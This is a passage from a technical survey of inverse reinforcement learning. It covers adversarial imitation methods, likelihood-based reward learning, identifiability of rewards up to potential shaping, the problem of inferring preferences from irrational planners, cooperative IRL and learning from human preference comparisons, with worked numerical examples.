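With small batches, a flexible network could raise the reward of the demonstrations without limit because no samples lay near them. Finn and colleagues found that this happened often, so they added the demonstrations to the samples. They also penalised abrupt changes in the reward along a trajectory and favoured rewards that rose steadily during each demonstration. Favouring a steady rise assumes that the task consists of approaching a goal, so the designers still put some knowledge of the task into the reward, even though they no longer picked its features.

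The main tests used a PR2, a two-armed research robot. People moved its arm by hand to give 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. One task was to place a dish gently in a rack. The researchers had first tried to write a reward for this themselves, but the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. The other task was to pour almonds into a cup, which the robot had to locate with a camera.

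| Task | Earlier method with a fixed sampler | Guided cost learning, policy trained with the reward | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a dish | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pour almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The robot never managed to pour with a simpler linear reward, so the neural network was necessary for that task. An attempt to learn the reward directly from camera pixels failed because too many rewards fitted the demonstrations.

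The last column shows how well the reward works by itself. When the researchers froze the pouring reward and used it to train new policies for new cup positions, the robot succeeded in only about a third of its attempts. The reward was reliable only near the trajectories used to train it. Finn and colleagues point out that a user can keep the policy and discard the reward. That is enough for imitation, but it loses the reusable task description that made IRL attractive.

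### Matching behaviour without keeping a reward

There may be no point in learning a reward if the user is going to discard it. Ho and Ermon (2016) started from this objection in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They showed that when the reward can be any function of state and action, running causal entropy IRL and then reinforcement learning produces the policy whose discounted visits to every state-action pair equal the demonstrator's. The rewards are only the multipliers that enforce this match, just as the weights $\theta$ enforced the match of features in Ziebart and colleagues' derivation, and a program can aim for the match directly.

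An exact match would be useless with a few recordings of a large world, since almost every state-action pair is missing from them and the learner would have to avoid all of those. Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL, uses a softer measure. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. In GAIL the discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not the demonstrator. Training alternates between improving the discriminator, which maximises

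$$\sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho(s,a)\,\log D(s,a)+\rho_E(s,a)\,\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

and improving the policy $\pi$ by a small step of reinforcement learning with $-\log D(s,a)$ as the reward. Here $\rho$ and $\rho_E$ are the learner's and the demonstrator's discounted visits to each pair. With a perfect discriminator, the maximum is smallest when the two policies visit every pair equally often.

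Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state world starts in L and always takes action 1, while the learner still acts at random. For each state-action pair, the best discriminator outputs the learner's share of the visits.

| State and action | Demonstrator's visits | Learner's visits | $D$ | Reward $-\ln D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, action 1 | 1 | 2.75 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| L, action 2 | 0 | 2.75 | 1 | 0 |
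| R, action 1 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| R, action 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 1 | 0 |

These rewards favour action 1 in both states, so the learner improves. Once it copies the demonstrator perfectly, the two sets of visits are the same and $D$ is one half, the equilibrium that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes. The reward for action 1 is then 0.69 in both L and R, so it no longer contains any preference for R. The data don't determine the reward for action 2, which neither agent takes any more. Ho and Ermon call the discriminator a "local cost function". It gives the current policy a direction for improvement, but stops doing so once the policy matches the demonstrator.

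GAIL imitated demonstrators well. Ho and Ermon compared it with behavioural cloning and two feature-matching methods on nine simulated control tasks. In the harder physical simulations, it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the demonstrator's performance. On a three-dimensional humanoid, it equalled the demonstrator with every size of dataset, whereas cloning never got above 60 per cent. Feature matching with linear rewards did worse than random actions on a four-legged walker. Cloning did better on one simple reaching task, where it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL generally needed fewer demonstrations than cloning, but it needed about as many attempts at a task as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true reward.

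### Getting the reward back out

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that a small change to the discriminator preserves the reward. An ideal discriminator compares how probable a trajectory is under the demonstrator and under the learner. The program already knows the learner's probability $q(\tau)$, since it controls the policy, so the network only has to learn the demonstrator's. Writing that in the maximum entropy form gives

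$$D_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\frac1Z\exp(R_\theta(\tau))}{\frac1Z\exp(R_\theta(\tau))+q(\tau)},$$

where $D_\theta$ is now the probability that the trajectory came from the demonstrator. At the end of training $D_\theta$ is still one half everywhere. But $R_\theta$ isn't flat, because it has to reproduce the demonstrator's probabilities whatever the learner does. The paper proves that training this discriminator is mathematically the same as guided cost learning.

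Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine turned the idea into adversarial IRL in 2017. Their discriminator judges single steps, which are less noisy than whole trajectories:

$$D=\frac{1}{1+\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-f(s,a,s')}}.$$

When the learner matches the demonstrator, $D$ is one half, so $\exp f$ equals $\pi(a\mid s)$ and $f$ is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability. This makes $f$ a poor reward when the environment changes. For the demonstrator who chooses action 1 nine times in ten, $f$ is $\ln 0.9\approx-0.11$ for action 1 and $\ln 0.1\approx-2.30$ for action 2, in both states. An agent that maximises $f$ always takes action 1. If someone swaps the two actions, the agent gets stuck in L, as the clone did earlier.

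Fu and his co-authors therefore built $f$ from two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The terms with $h$ have exactly the form of potential shaping, so $h$ can absorb whatever is convenient for choosing the next action, and $g$ is left to describe the state. Why this can work follows from the soft Bellman equation. If the true reward depends only on the state and every action has a certain outcome, then

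$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)=r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

The two expressions match when $g$ is the reward and $h$ is the value, each up to a constant. In the two-state world, setting $f$ equal to $-0.11$ for moves to R and $-2.30$ for moves to L gives four equations that require $g(R)-g(L)\approx2.44$, the same difference as in the earlier calculation. An agent that discards $h$ and trains on $g$ after the swap learns to take action 2, which leads to R.

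Fu and his co-authors tested transfer by learning a reward in one simulation and using it to train a new policy in another. In one test, a point had to get through a maze after a wall had moved. In the other, a four-legged robot had to walk with two legs disabled. Rewards that depended only on the state produced successful policies in both tests, although the disabled robot did clearly worse than one trained on the true reward. Rewards that could also depend on the action failed, as did a policy copied over from GAIL.

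The restriction to states has a cost. If a demonstrator is saving effort, part of the reward attaches to the action, and $g(s)$ can't express it. The designer has to know in advance that the task concerns where the agent is and not what it does there, which is again a piece of hand design, though a much smaller one than a list of features. (The conditions under which transfer is provably possible are stricter than this example suggests.)

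### Training without an opponent

In adversarial training each network learns against a target that the other keeps moving. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, blame this arrangement for unstable training and for results that depend heavily on the settings. The alternative they favour asks a more direct question: if the demonstrator were soft-optimal for the reward $r_\theta$, how probable would the recorded actions be? Discounted over time and averaged over the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$, the logarithm of that probability is

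$$\ell(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}[V_\theta(s_0)].$$

Substituting the soft Bellman equation into $\log\pi=Q-V$ gives the second form. The values at successive states cancel, as the potentials did in reward shaping, leaving only the first. Chen and colleagues show that several methods that look different all maximise this quantity or a close variant of it.

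Maximum-likelihood IRL trains an explicit reward network by alternating one round of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward, so it never solves the full decision problem inside the loop. According to Chen and colleagues, training is guaranteed to converge if the program computes each policy exactly and uses suitably small steps. If the reward is linear in its parameters, the likelihood also reaches its maximum. A neural network isn't linear, so training may end at a lower likelihood.

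IQ-Learn (2021) manages with a single network, for the Q-values. The soft Bellman equation can be turned around to give the reward that a set of Q-values implies:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a).$$

The same Q-values give the policy, so there is no separate reward or policy to train. This makes the method fast, but Chen and colleagues warn that it mixes the dynamics into the reward. For example, suppose the demonstrator in the two-state world has Q-values of $-0.11$ for action 1 and $-2.30$ for action 2 in both states. Then $V$ is zero everywhere, so the implied reward for each action equals its Q-value. This is the same reward for pressing the right button that failed after the swap. A reward of 2.44 for being in R gives the recordings the same likelihood, so the penalty the user adds determines which reward the method learns.

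Neither method promises that every update improves the fit, and this was the gap that Chen and colleagues set out to close. Their framework, trust region reward optimisation, starts from the current reward $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and holds its policy fixed, which gives an approximation $\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)$ that is easy to compute. They prove that

$$\ell(\theta)\;\ge\;\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)-C\,\epsilon(\theta),$$

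where $\epsilon(\theta)$ is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair and $C$ depends on the number of actions, the discount and the largest allowed reward. The two sides are equal at the current reward. A program that always moves to the $\theta$ with the highest right-hand side can therefore never lower the likelihood, provided it computes each policy exactly.

The guarantee that the procedure never lowers the likelihood is weaker than it sounds, because the procedure, followed exactly, never changes the reward. For the two-state world with rewards up to 1, the formula gives a $C$ of about 111,000. If no reward changes by more than $\epsilon$, then $\ell_{\text{old}}$ can rise by at most $20\epsilon$, because each policy's discounted visits add up to 10. The penalty is thousands of times larger than any possible gain, so the right-hand side is highest when the reward doesn't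 change. The same is true in every world, because the gain is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and $C$ is always larger than $2/(1-\gamma)$.

Chen and colleagues say that $C$ is often too large, which makes updates very small. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces it with a coefficient that adjusts during training, and it computes policies only approximately. The proof doesn't cover these changes, so the evidence for PIRO comes from its experiments. The table gives average scores over five runs on simulated walking and running tasks.

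| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning | GAIL | Adversarial IRL | IQ-Learn | Maximum-likelihood IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 1,632 | 997 | 991 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 418 | 508 | 281 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 384 | 4,158 | 73 | 3,023 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 1,034 | 3,536 | 14 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Half-cheetah | 12,266 | 221 | 1,299 | 2,251 | 3,826 | 11,873 | 12,587 |

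Maximum-likelihood IRL accounts for most of the improvement over the adversarial methods, and PIRO adds another 1 to 18 per cent. PIRO's lead is larger on some robotics tasks. In the largest of three mazes, it scored 8.8, compared with 11.5 for the demonstrator and at most 3.4 for any other method. But it is slow, taking 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL.

The adversarial methods may be better than this comparison suggests. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GAIL scored less than a tenth of the demonstrator's total on the humanoid, a task on which Ho and Ermon had reported that it matched the demonstrator perfectly. Chen and colleagues used a single demonstration per task, the same training budget for every method, and a later version of the simulator's humanoid. The difference in results at least supports their complaint that adversarial training is sensitive to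 its settings.

These scores measure how well the policies imitate and give little information about the rewards. In a smaller test of reuse, Chen and colleagues learned a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft in still air, then used it to train a new policy in random wind. The new policy usually landed the spacecraft, but they report no success rate. Nine years after the almond-pouring experiment, the evidence that policies could imitate well was much stronger than the evidence that learned rewards could be reused.

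### How many demonstrations a reward needs

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) worked out how quickly the learned reward should approach the right one as demonstrations are added. They consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features and assume that different weights always lead to different behaviour. With $n$ demonstrations, the squared error in the weights and the excess mismatch between the learned and demonstrated trajectories both shrink in proportion to $1/n$. Earlier results for IRL had guaranteed only $1/\sqrt n$. Under the new bound, reducing the mismatch tenfold takes ten times as many demonstrations rather than a hundred times as many.

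In the two-state world, for example, an observer estimates the reward difference of 2.44 from how often the demonstrator takes action 1. The typical error in that estimate is about 0.37 after 100 independent moves and about 0.12 after 1,000, so ten times as many moves reduce the squared error by a factor of ten.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can estimate the weights faster than this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, when each action in a given state has only one possible outcome and one of the candidate rewards explains the demonstrator. If none does, the estimate approaches the candidate that fits best. Errors count only to the extent that they affect behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations took place, so a small error there doesn't guarantee a small error in a different environment. The results are theoretical and don't extend to a neural network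 that learns its own features.

Cloning achieves the same $1/n$ rate as IRL if the demonstrator's policy has a simple form with $d$ features. IRL needs fewer demonstrations when the reward is simple and the resulting policy is complicated, as with Abbeel and Ng's grid of 64 regions. Cloning has the advantage when the policy is simple and the reward is complicated.

### From taxi routes to Google Maps

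Route choice suits IRL well because a road map supplies the dynamics, but the size of the map makes the problem difficult. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, by Barnes and colleagues, fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery against one another. Rawat and Rust describe it as the largest published real-world application of IRL to date. Ziebart and colleagues' earlier taxi study used 22 weights and about 13,000 trips.

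The main result is a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality worldwide over an existing method that scores routes by travel time plus penalties for undesirable features. Route quality is the share of trips on which the suggested route is exactly the one the traveller took. The percentages are relative, so if the old method had matched half of all trips, a 16 per cent improvement would mean matching 58 per cent.

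This is good evidence that a learned reward can predict choices better than a hand-built one, at a scale where nobody could tune the weights by hand. It doesn't measure whether people arrive sooner or enjoy the journey more. If a traveller takes a bad road out of habit, predicting that road counts as correct. If some travellers were following the app's directions, part of the agreement between predictions and choices reflects the app's earlier suggestions.

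### Rewards from example text

A language model fits the same framework. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the dynamics are trivial, since each token extends the text. Developers commonly teach a model to answer questions by supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning in this framework because the model learns to make the tokens of example answers more probable.

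Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that entropy-regularised IRL can give exactly the same fitted policy as supervised fine-tuning on the same data. This happens when the candidate rewards are the logarithms of the action probabilities of all the policies a network can express. As with the button-pressing reward, a reward flexible enough to represent "choose whatever the demonstrator chose" carries no more information than the copied policy. To improve on fine-tuning, a method has to restrict the reward or use something besides the recorded answers.

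Wulfmeier and colleagues, in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adapted IQ-Learn to text. Their objective is the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus a term that penalises certain implied rewards by linking the Q-values of successive tokens. Training needs no text beyond the demonstrations. They found advantages over plain fine-tuning, mainly that the model gave more varied answers while still doing the task well.

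Li, Zeng and colleagues, in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024), had the model write its own answers. Their method learns a reward that ranks the human answers above the model's, trains the model on that reward and repeats, much as guided cost learning did with the robot's attempts. Models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored higher on standard tests than models that had only been fine-tuned. The model's own answers provide examples of the mistakes it currently makes, which fixed recordings lack. Training also takes more computation, because the model has to generate new text in every round.

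## What demonstrations cannot reveal about a reward

Ambiguity about the demonstrator's reward would remain an obstacle to reusing a learned reward even with perfect training and unlimited recordings. An observer who knows a soft-optimal demonstrator's exact policy, the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature can still recover the reward only up to potential shaping. Magnac and Thesmar proved this in 2002 for the economists' model of dynamic choice, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved the corresponding result for IRL in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

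### Any value function will do

For a soft-optimal demonstrator at temperature 1, rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The recordings determine the probabilities on the right-hand side, but not the values $V$. If two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ lead to the same policy, the log-probabilities cancel when one formula is subtracted from the other:

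$$r_2(s,a)-r_1(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),\qquad \Phi=V_1-V_2.$$

This is the shaping term, averaged over the next state. Kang shows that the converse also holds, because shaping shifts every Q-value in a state by the same amount.

Cao and colleagues also prove that no choice of values is impossible. Take any function $v$, put it in place of $V$ in the first formula, and let $g(s)$ be the amount by which the soft-optimal values for the resulting reward exceed $v(s)$. The soft Bellman equation then reduces to

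$$\exp g(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\Big(\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,g(s')\Big).$$

The right-hand side is at most $\exp(\gamma\max g)$, so $\max g\le\gamma\max g$. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, the maximum can't be positive. By the same argument, the minimum can't be negative. So $g$ is zero everywhere, and $v$ is the value function for that reward.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. A world with $n$ states and $k$ actions has $nk$ rewards, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That is $n$ too few. In the two-state world, the observer has two numbers for four rewards. One of the two missing numbers is a constant added to every reward, and the other can change what an agent does in a new environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the result to continuous states and actions, so it applies to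 robots too.

### The swapped actions again

Suppose the true reward in the two-state world is 1 in R and 0 in L, and an IRL method returns a version shaped with $\Phi(R)=10$ and $\Phi(L)=0$.

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward | Next state | Next state after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, action 1 | 0 | 9 | R | L |
| L, action 2 | 0 | 0 | L | R |
| R, action 1 | 1 | 0 | R | L |
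| R, action 2 | 1 | −9 | L | R |

Under either reward, a soft-optimal demonstrator takes action 1 in 71 per cent of moves in both states. If someone then swaps the effects of the two actions, an agent that maximises the shaped reward stays in L by repeating action 1. It collects a shaped reward of 9 at every step but no true reward. An agent that maximises the true reward would move to R and earn a true reward of 9 in total from the same start.

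The agent settles in L whenever $\Phi(R)$ exceeds $\Phi(L)$ by more than 0.5, so the potential doesn't have to be extreme. The button-pressing reward from the previous section is the case $v=0$ and fails in the same way.

This doesn't contradict the shaping theorem, in which the bonus depends on the state the agent reaches. The table attaches the bonus to the action that used to reach that state, so after the swap, action 1 still earns the bonus for going to R even though it now leads to L. Economics has a related problem called the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policies, so a model fitted to the old behaviour gives wrong predictions.

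### Information that settles the matter

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. Call this action $a_s$. The first formula, applied to $a_s$ and rearranged, becomes an equation for the values alone:

$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

The equation for the state values has exactly one solution, and those values then determine all the other rewards. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, replacement is the action whose reward is known, because the model includes the price of a new engine.

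Kang calls this assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", since some reward of this form fits any policy. That holds only while the dynamics stay the same. Suppose an observer of the two-state world assumes that action 2 earns nothing in either state, when it really earns 1 in R. The equation gives both states the same value, and the inferred reward is 0.9 for taking action 1 in either state. This reward fits the recordings perfectly, but it leads the agent to L after the swap.

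Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. According to Kang, this determines the reward up to a constant exactly when, for every non-constant potential, there is at least one state where the expected next value of the potential depends on the action. The two-state world meets this condition because action 1 leads to $R$ and action 2 to $L$, and any non-constant potential $\Phi$ has different values at $R$ and $L$. The condition fails in a world that alternates between day and night whatever the agent does. The demonstrator can't influence when night comes, so their choices don't reveal whether they prefer the day.

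Adversarial IRL, whose rewards still worked after a wall was moved and two legs were disabled, relies on this option. Kang lists four conditions for its guarantee: a reward that depends only on the state, deterministic dynamics, a sufficiently connected and fully covered set of states, and training that reaches the exact equilibrium. If any condition fails, the reward is ambiguous again. Real robots rarely have deterministic dynamics, and adversarial training may never reach the exact equilibrium.

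The observer can also watch the demonstrator under different conditions. The next table gives the share of moves in which a soft-optimal demonstrator takes action 1 under three rewards that are indistinguishable in the original world.

| Reward | Original world | Discount of 0.5 | Last move before the world ends | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in R, 0 in L | 71% | 62% | 50% | 29% |
| 0.9 for action 1 | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
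| Shaped reward | 71% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Any one of the last three columns is enough to distinguish these rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two discount factors, or two sets of dynamics, determine the reward up to a constant if the two conditions differ enough. They differ enough if a shaping term in one can equal a shaping term in the other at every state and action only when at least one of the potentials is constant. A deadline can serve the same purpose, because the future counts for less as the end approaches. In that case, the observer must know the reward at the end, and the rewards before it must not change over time.

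Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who can choose the environments can identify a state-only reward except for its scale and an added constant. The scale stays unknown because their demonstrators are perfectly optimal and make no mistakes that would reveal it. Even the constant can matter if a new environment has an exit with a fixed reward, as in the earlier locked-door example.

These theorems assume exact knowledge of the policies. Suppose the two discount factors are 0.9 and 0.89. At 0.89, the first two rewards in the table predict action 1 in 70.9 and 71.1 per cent of moves. An observer would need about 200,000 moves before this difference was twice the typical sampling error. Cao and colleagues make the same point, noting that the linear equations behind their proof can magnify small errors in the estimated probabilities. It's also hard to find two people who want exactly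 the same things but discount the future differently.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, studied an observer who can act to change the conditions. In their games, a leader commits to a policy and a soft-optimal follower responds. In one application, a ranger plans patrols against poachers. A ranger who never changes the patrol learns how poachers respond to it, but may learn little about how they would respond to another. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games every fixed policy has this limitation. However many responses the leader records under such a policy, no algorithm can guarantee, with probability above one half, that the leader's loss falls below a certain positive level. Their own algorithm varies the leader's policy to provoke informative responses, and its loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ interactions.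 They also prove that no algorithm can beat this rate in the hardest games. The guarantee covers repeated one-shot games with known features and a known follower temperature, which leaves out most of the planning problems in which IRL is useful.

### Keeping every reward that fits

An observer without this extra information can still avoid committing to one reward. The feasible reward set contains every reward consistent with the observed behaviour. For the perfect demonstrator of the two-state world, it was the set with $r_R\ge r_L$. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extended the idea to several demonstrators who all make mistakes. For each demonstrator $k$, the user declares a maximum loss $\epsilon^k$. A reward $r$ stays in the set if, for every demonstrator,

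$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_k)\le\epsilon^k,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, because otherwise shrinking all of them would satisfy any limit. These conditions are linear once the program includes the state values as extra unknowns, so a linear program can search the set. Each new demonstrator can only shrink it.

The demonstrator who starts in L and chooses action 1 nine times in ten collects 8.1 of a possible 9 under the true reward for "be in R", a loss of 0.09 on this scale. For simplicity, suppose the rewards depend only on the state, so that $r_L+r_R=1$. If the user declares a maximum loss of 0.09, the feasible values of $r_R$ run from 0.44 to 1. If the user is too optimistic and declares 0.05, they run from 0.47 to 0.78, which excludes the true value of 1. All the guarantees assume that the declared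 maximum is at least as large as the demonstrator's actual loss.

If that assumption holds, the set can approach the rewards under which the unseen optimal policy is best, even when no demonstrator is close to optimal. The demonstrators need to make different mistakes so that together they rule out every seriously wrong reward. Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and didn't use the others. From the feasible set, the program chose the reward that best separated the demonstrators from a much worse policy. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible return under the learned reward, so zero is ideal.

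| Demonstrators | Feasible set, one demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, one demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |

Maximum entropy IRL hardly improves in the first row because it fits one reward to the pooled recordings, in which nearly everyone walks past nearly every portal. More recordings of the same kind can't correct this.

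A second test used a small language model and arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools, with each demonstrator competent in only one. The learned score ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy and 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers built the demonstrators themselves in both tests. With real people, the user needs another source of information about how far each person falls short. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits by trial and error when they are unknown.

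### What people want and how badly they plan

The remedies so far assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns wants into actions, or at least how much the demonstrator loses by doing it badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly has to find a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

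Every reward function belongs to some such pair, since a planner could ignore the reward and always output $\pi$. Consider a person in the two-state world who always goes to R. They may want to be in R and plan well, or they may want to be in L and reliably choose the worst action for getting there. They may also have no preference and follow a fixed habit. Watching them after the swap doesn't separate the first two explanations. The person who wants R and plans well switches to action 2. The person who wants L and plans badly does too, because action 2 is now the worst choice for being in L. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives the same behaviour in every environment, so the extra environments that resolved the shaping ambiguity can't resolve this one.

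A scientist would normally reject the hopeless planner as far-fetched and prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits the behaviour yields the policy by a trivial step, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Three strange pairs come close to this minimum:

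- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that maximises only the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does;
- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does.

Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also adds almost nothing to its length, so we can't use a preference for short programs to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

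The other half of the argument is less secure, because it is a conjecture and its measure of length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that the sensible pair, the one people would recognise as a fair account of someone's wants and weaknesses, is considerably more complex than the strange ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so a sensible pair includes choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. The sign reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture, however, and it is the most harmful case, because a machine that adopted $-R$ would work against the person.

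No practical method considers all planners equally. Most assume a soft-optimal demonstrator, so it matters how wrong the inferred reward becomes when that assumption is only nearly true. A wrong temperature does little harm, because it multiplies all the candidate rewards by the same number. A wrong discount factor does more. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 is equally likely to choose a reward of 1 now or a prize 20 steps later. The prize must be worth $1/0.9^{20}\approx 8.2$ to them. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 would infer a value of only 2.8, and a machine using this estimate would choose an immediate reward of 3 over the prize, even if the prize were also available immediately.

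In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate derived the exact conditions that a departure from the assumed model must meet for the error in the reward to stay below a chosen limit. They concluded that very mild departures can cause very large errors.

In 2019, Shah and co-authors tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one, using simulated demonstrators with biases such as short-sightedness. Armstrong and Mindermann, who saw an early version, described a neural-network planner that starts out soft-optimal and then adapts to a demonstrator's systematic mistakes, and they called it a promising first try. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the added flexibility.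 The method also had to start from near-rational planning or from tasks with known rewards, and Armstrong and Mindermann consider this kind of outside knowledge unavoidable.

### Assumptions from outside the data

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that rewards can be inferred from behaviour with the help of a few assumptions. People infer one another's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and which mistakes they tend to make. These normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, can't come from observed behaviour alone. The soft-optimal model is a strong assumption of this kind. A weaker one might be that people rarely work steadily against their own interests, which would exclude the hopeless planner but still allow many other explanations.

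In ordinary IRL, the demonstrator acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot updates its beliefs about the reward as the person acts, as in Bayesian IRL. It doesn't adopt the person's wants as its own, so if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it brings them coffee but doesn't want coffee itself. The person has a reason to teach the robot, and the robot to learn, because both gain when the robot understands the reward.

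The demonstration that best teaches a robot the reward may not be the one that earns the most reward itself. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes many more. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51, and the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot using ordinary IRL then infers that staples are worth more, but not how much more, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

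Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a navigation task with two areas of high reward. In an expert demonstration, the demonstrator went straight to the better area, and the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The robot estimated the whole reward better after a teaching demonstration in which the demonstrator visited both areas.

Finding the best pair of policies for such a game is hard in general, but here the only hidden information is the person's reward. The robot can therefore choose actions from the current state and its present beliefs about the reward, without keeping the whole history. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person has full information to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. The method also works for people who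 don't act perfectly rationally, and in larger problems the computed solutions again involved teaching.

Cooperative IRL still needs a model of the person, now as a teacher. The optimal pair of policies is the best the person and the robot could do if they agreed beforehand on how to behave. A robot that expects teaching will misread someone who is making staples and not trying to teach, and it could equally mistake teaching for ordinary work if that is what it expects. The planner problem therefore remains, although people who know that a robot is learning from them can try to be clear.

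### Asking which outcome is better

A person can also judge behaviour without producing any. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and co-authors showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which they preferred. This suits tasks that are easier to recognise than to specify or demonstrate. Rawat and Rust cite the paper's example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The model assumes that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

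$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{\exp\sum_{1} r(s_t,a_t)}{\exp\sum_{1} r(s_t,a_t)+\exp\sum_{2} r(s_t,a_t)},$$

where each sum covers one clip. Training repeats three steps, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* summarises. The agent produces trajectories and improves its policy on the current reward, people compare pairs of segments from those trajectories, and supervised learning fits the reward to their answers. With about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward.

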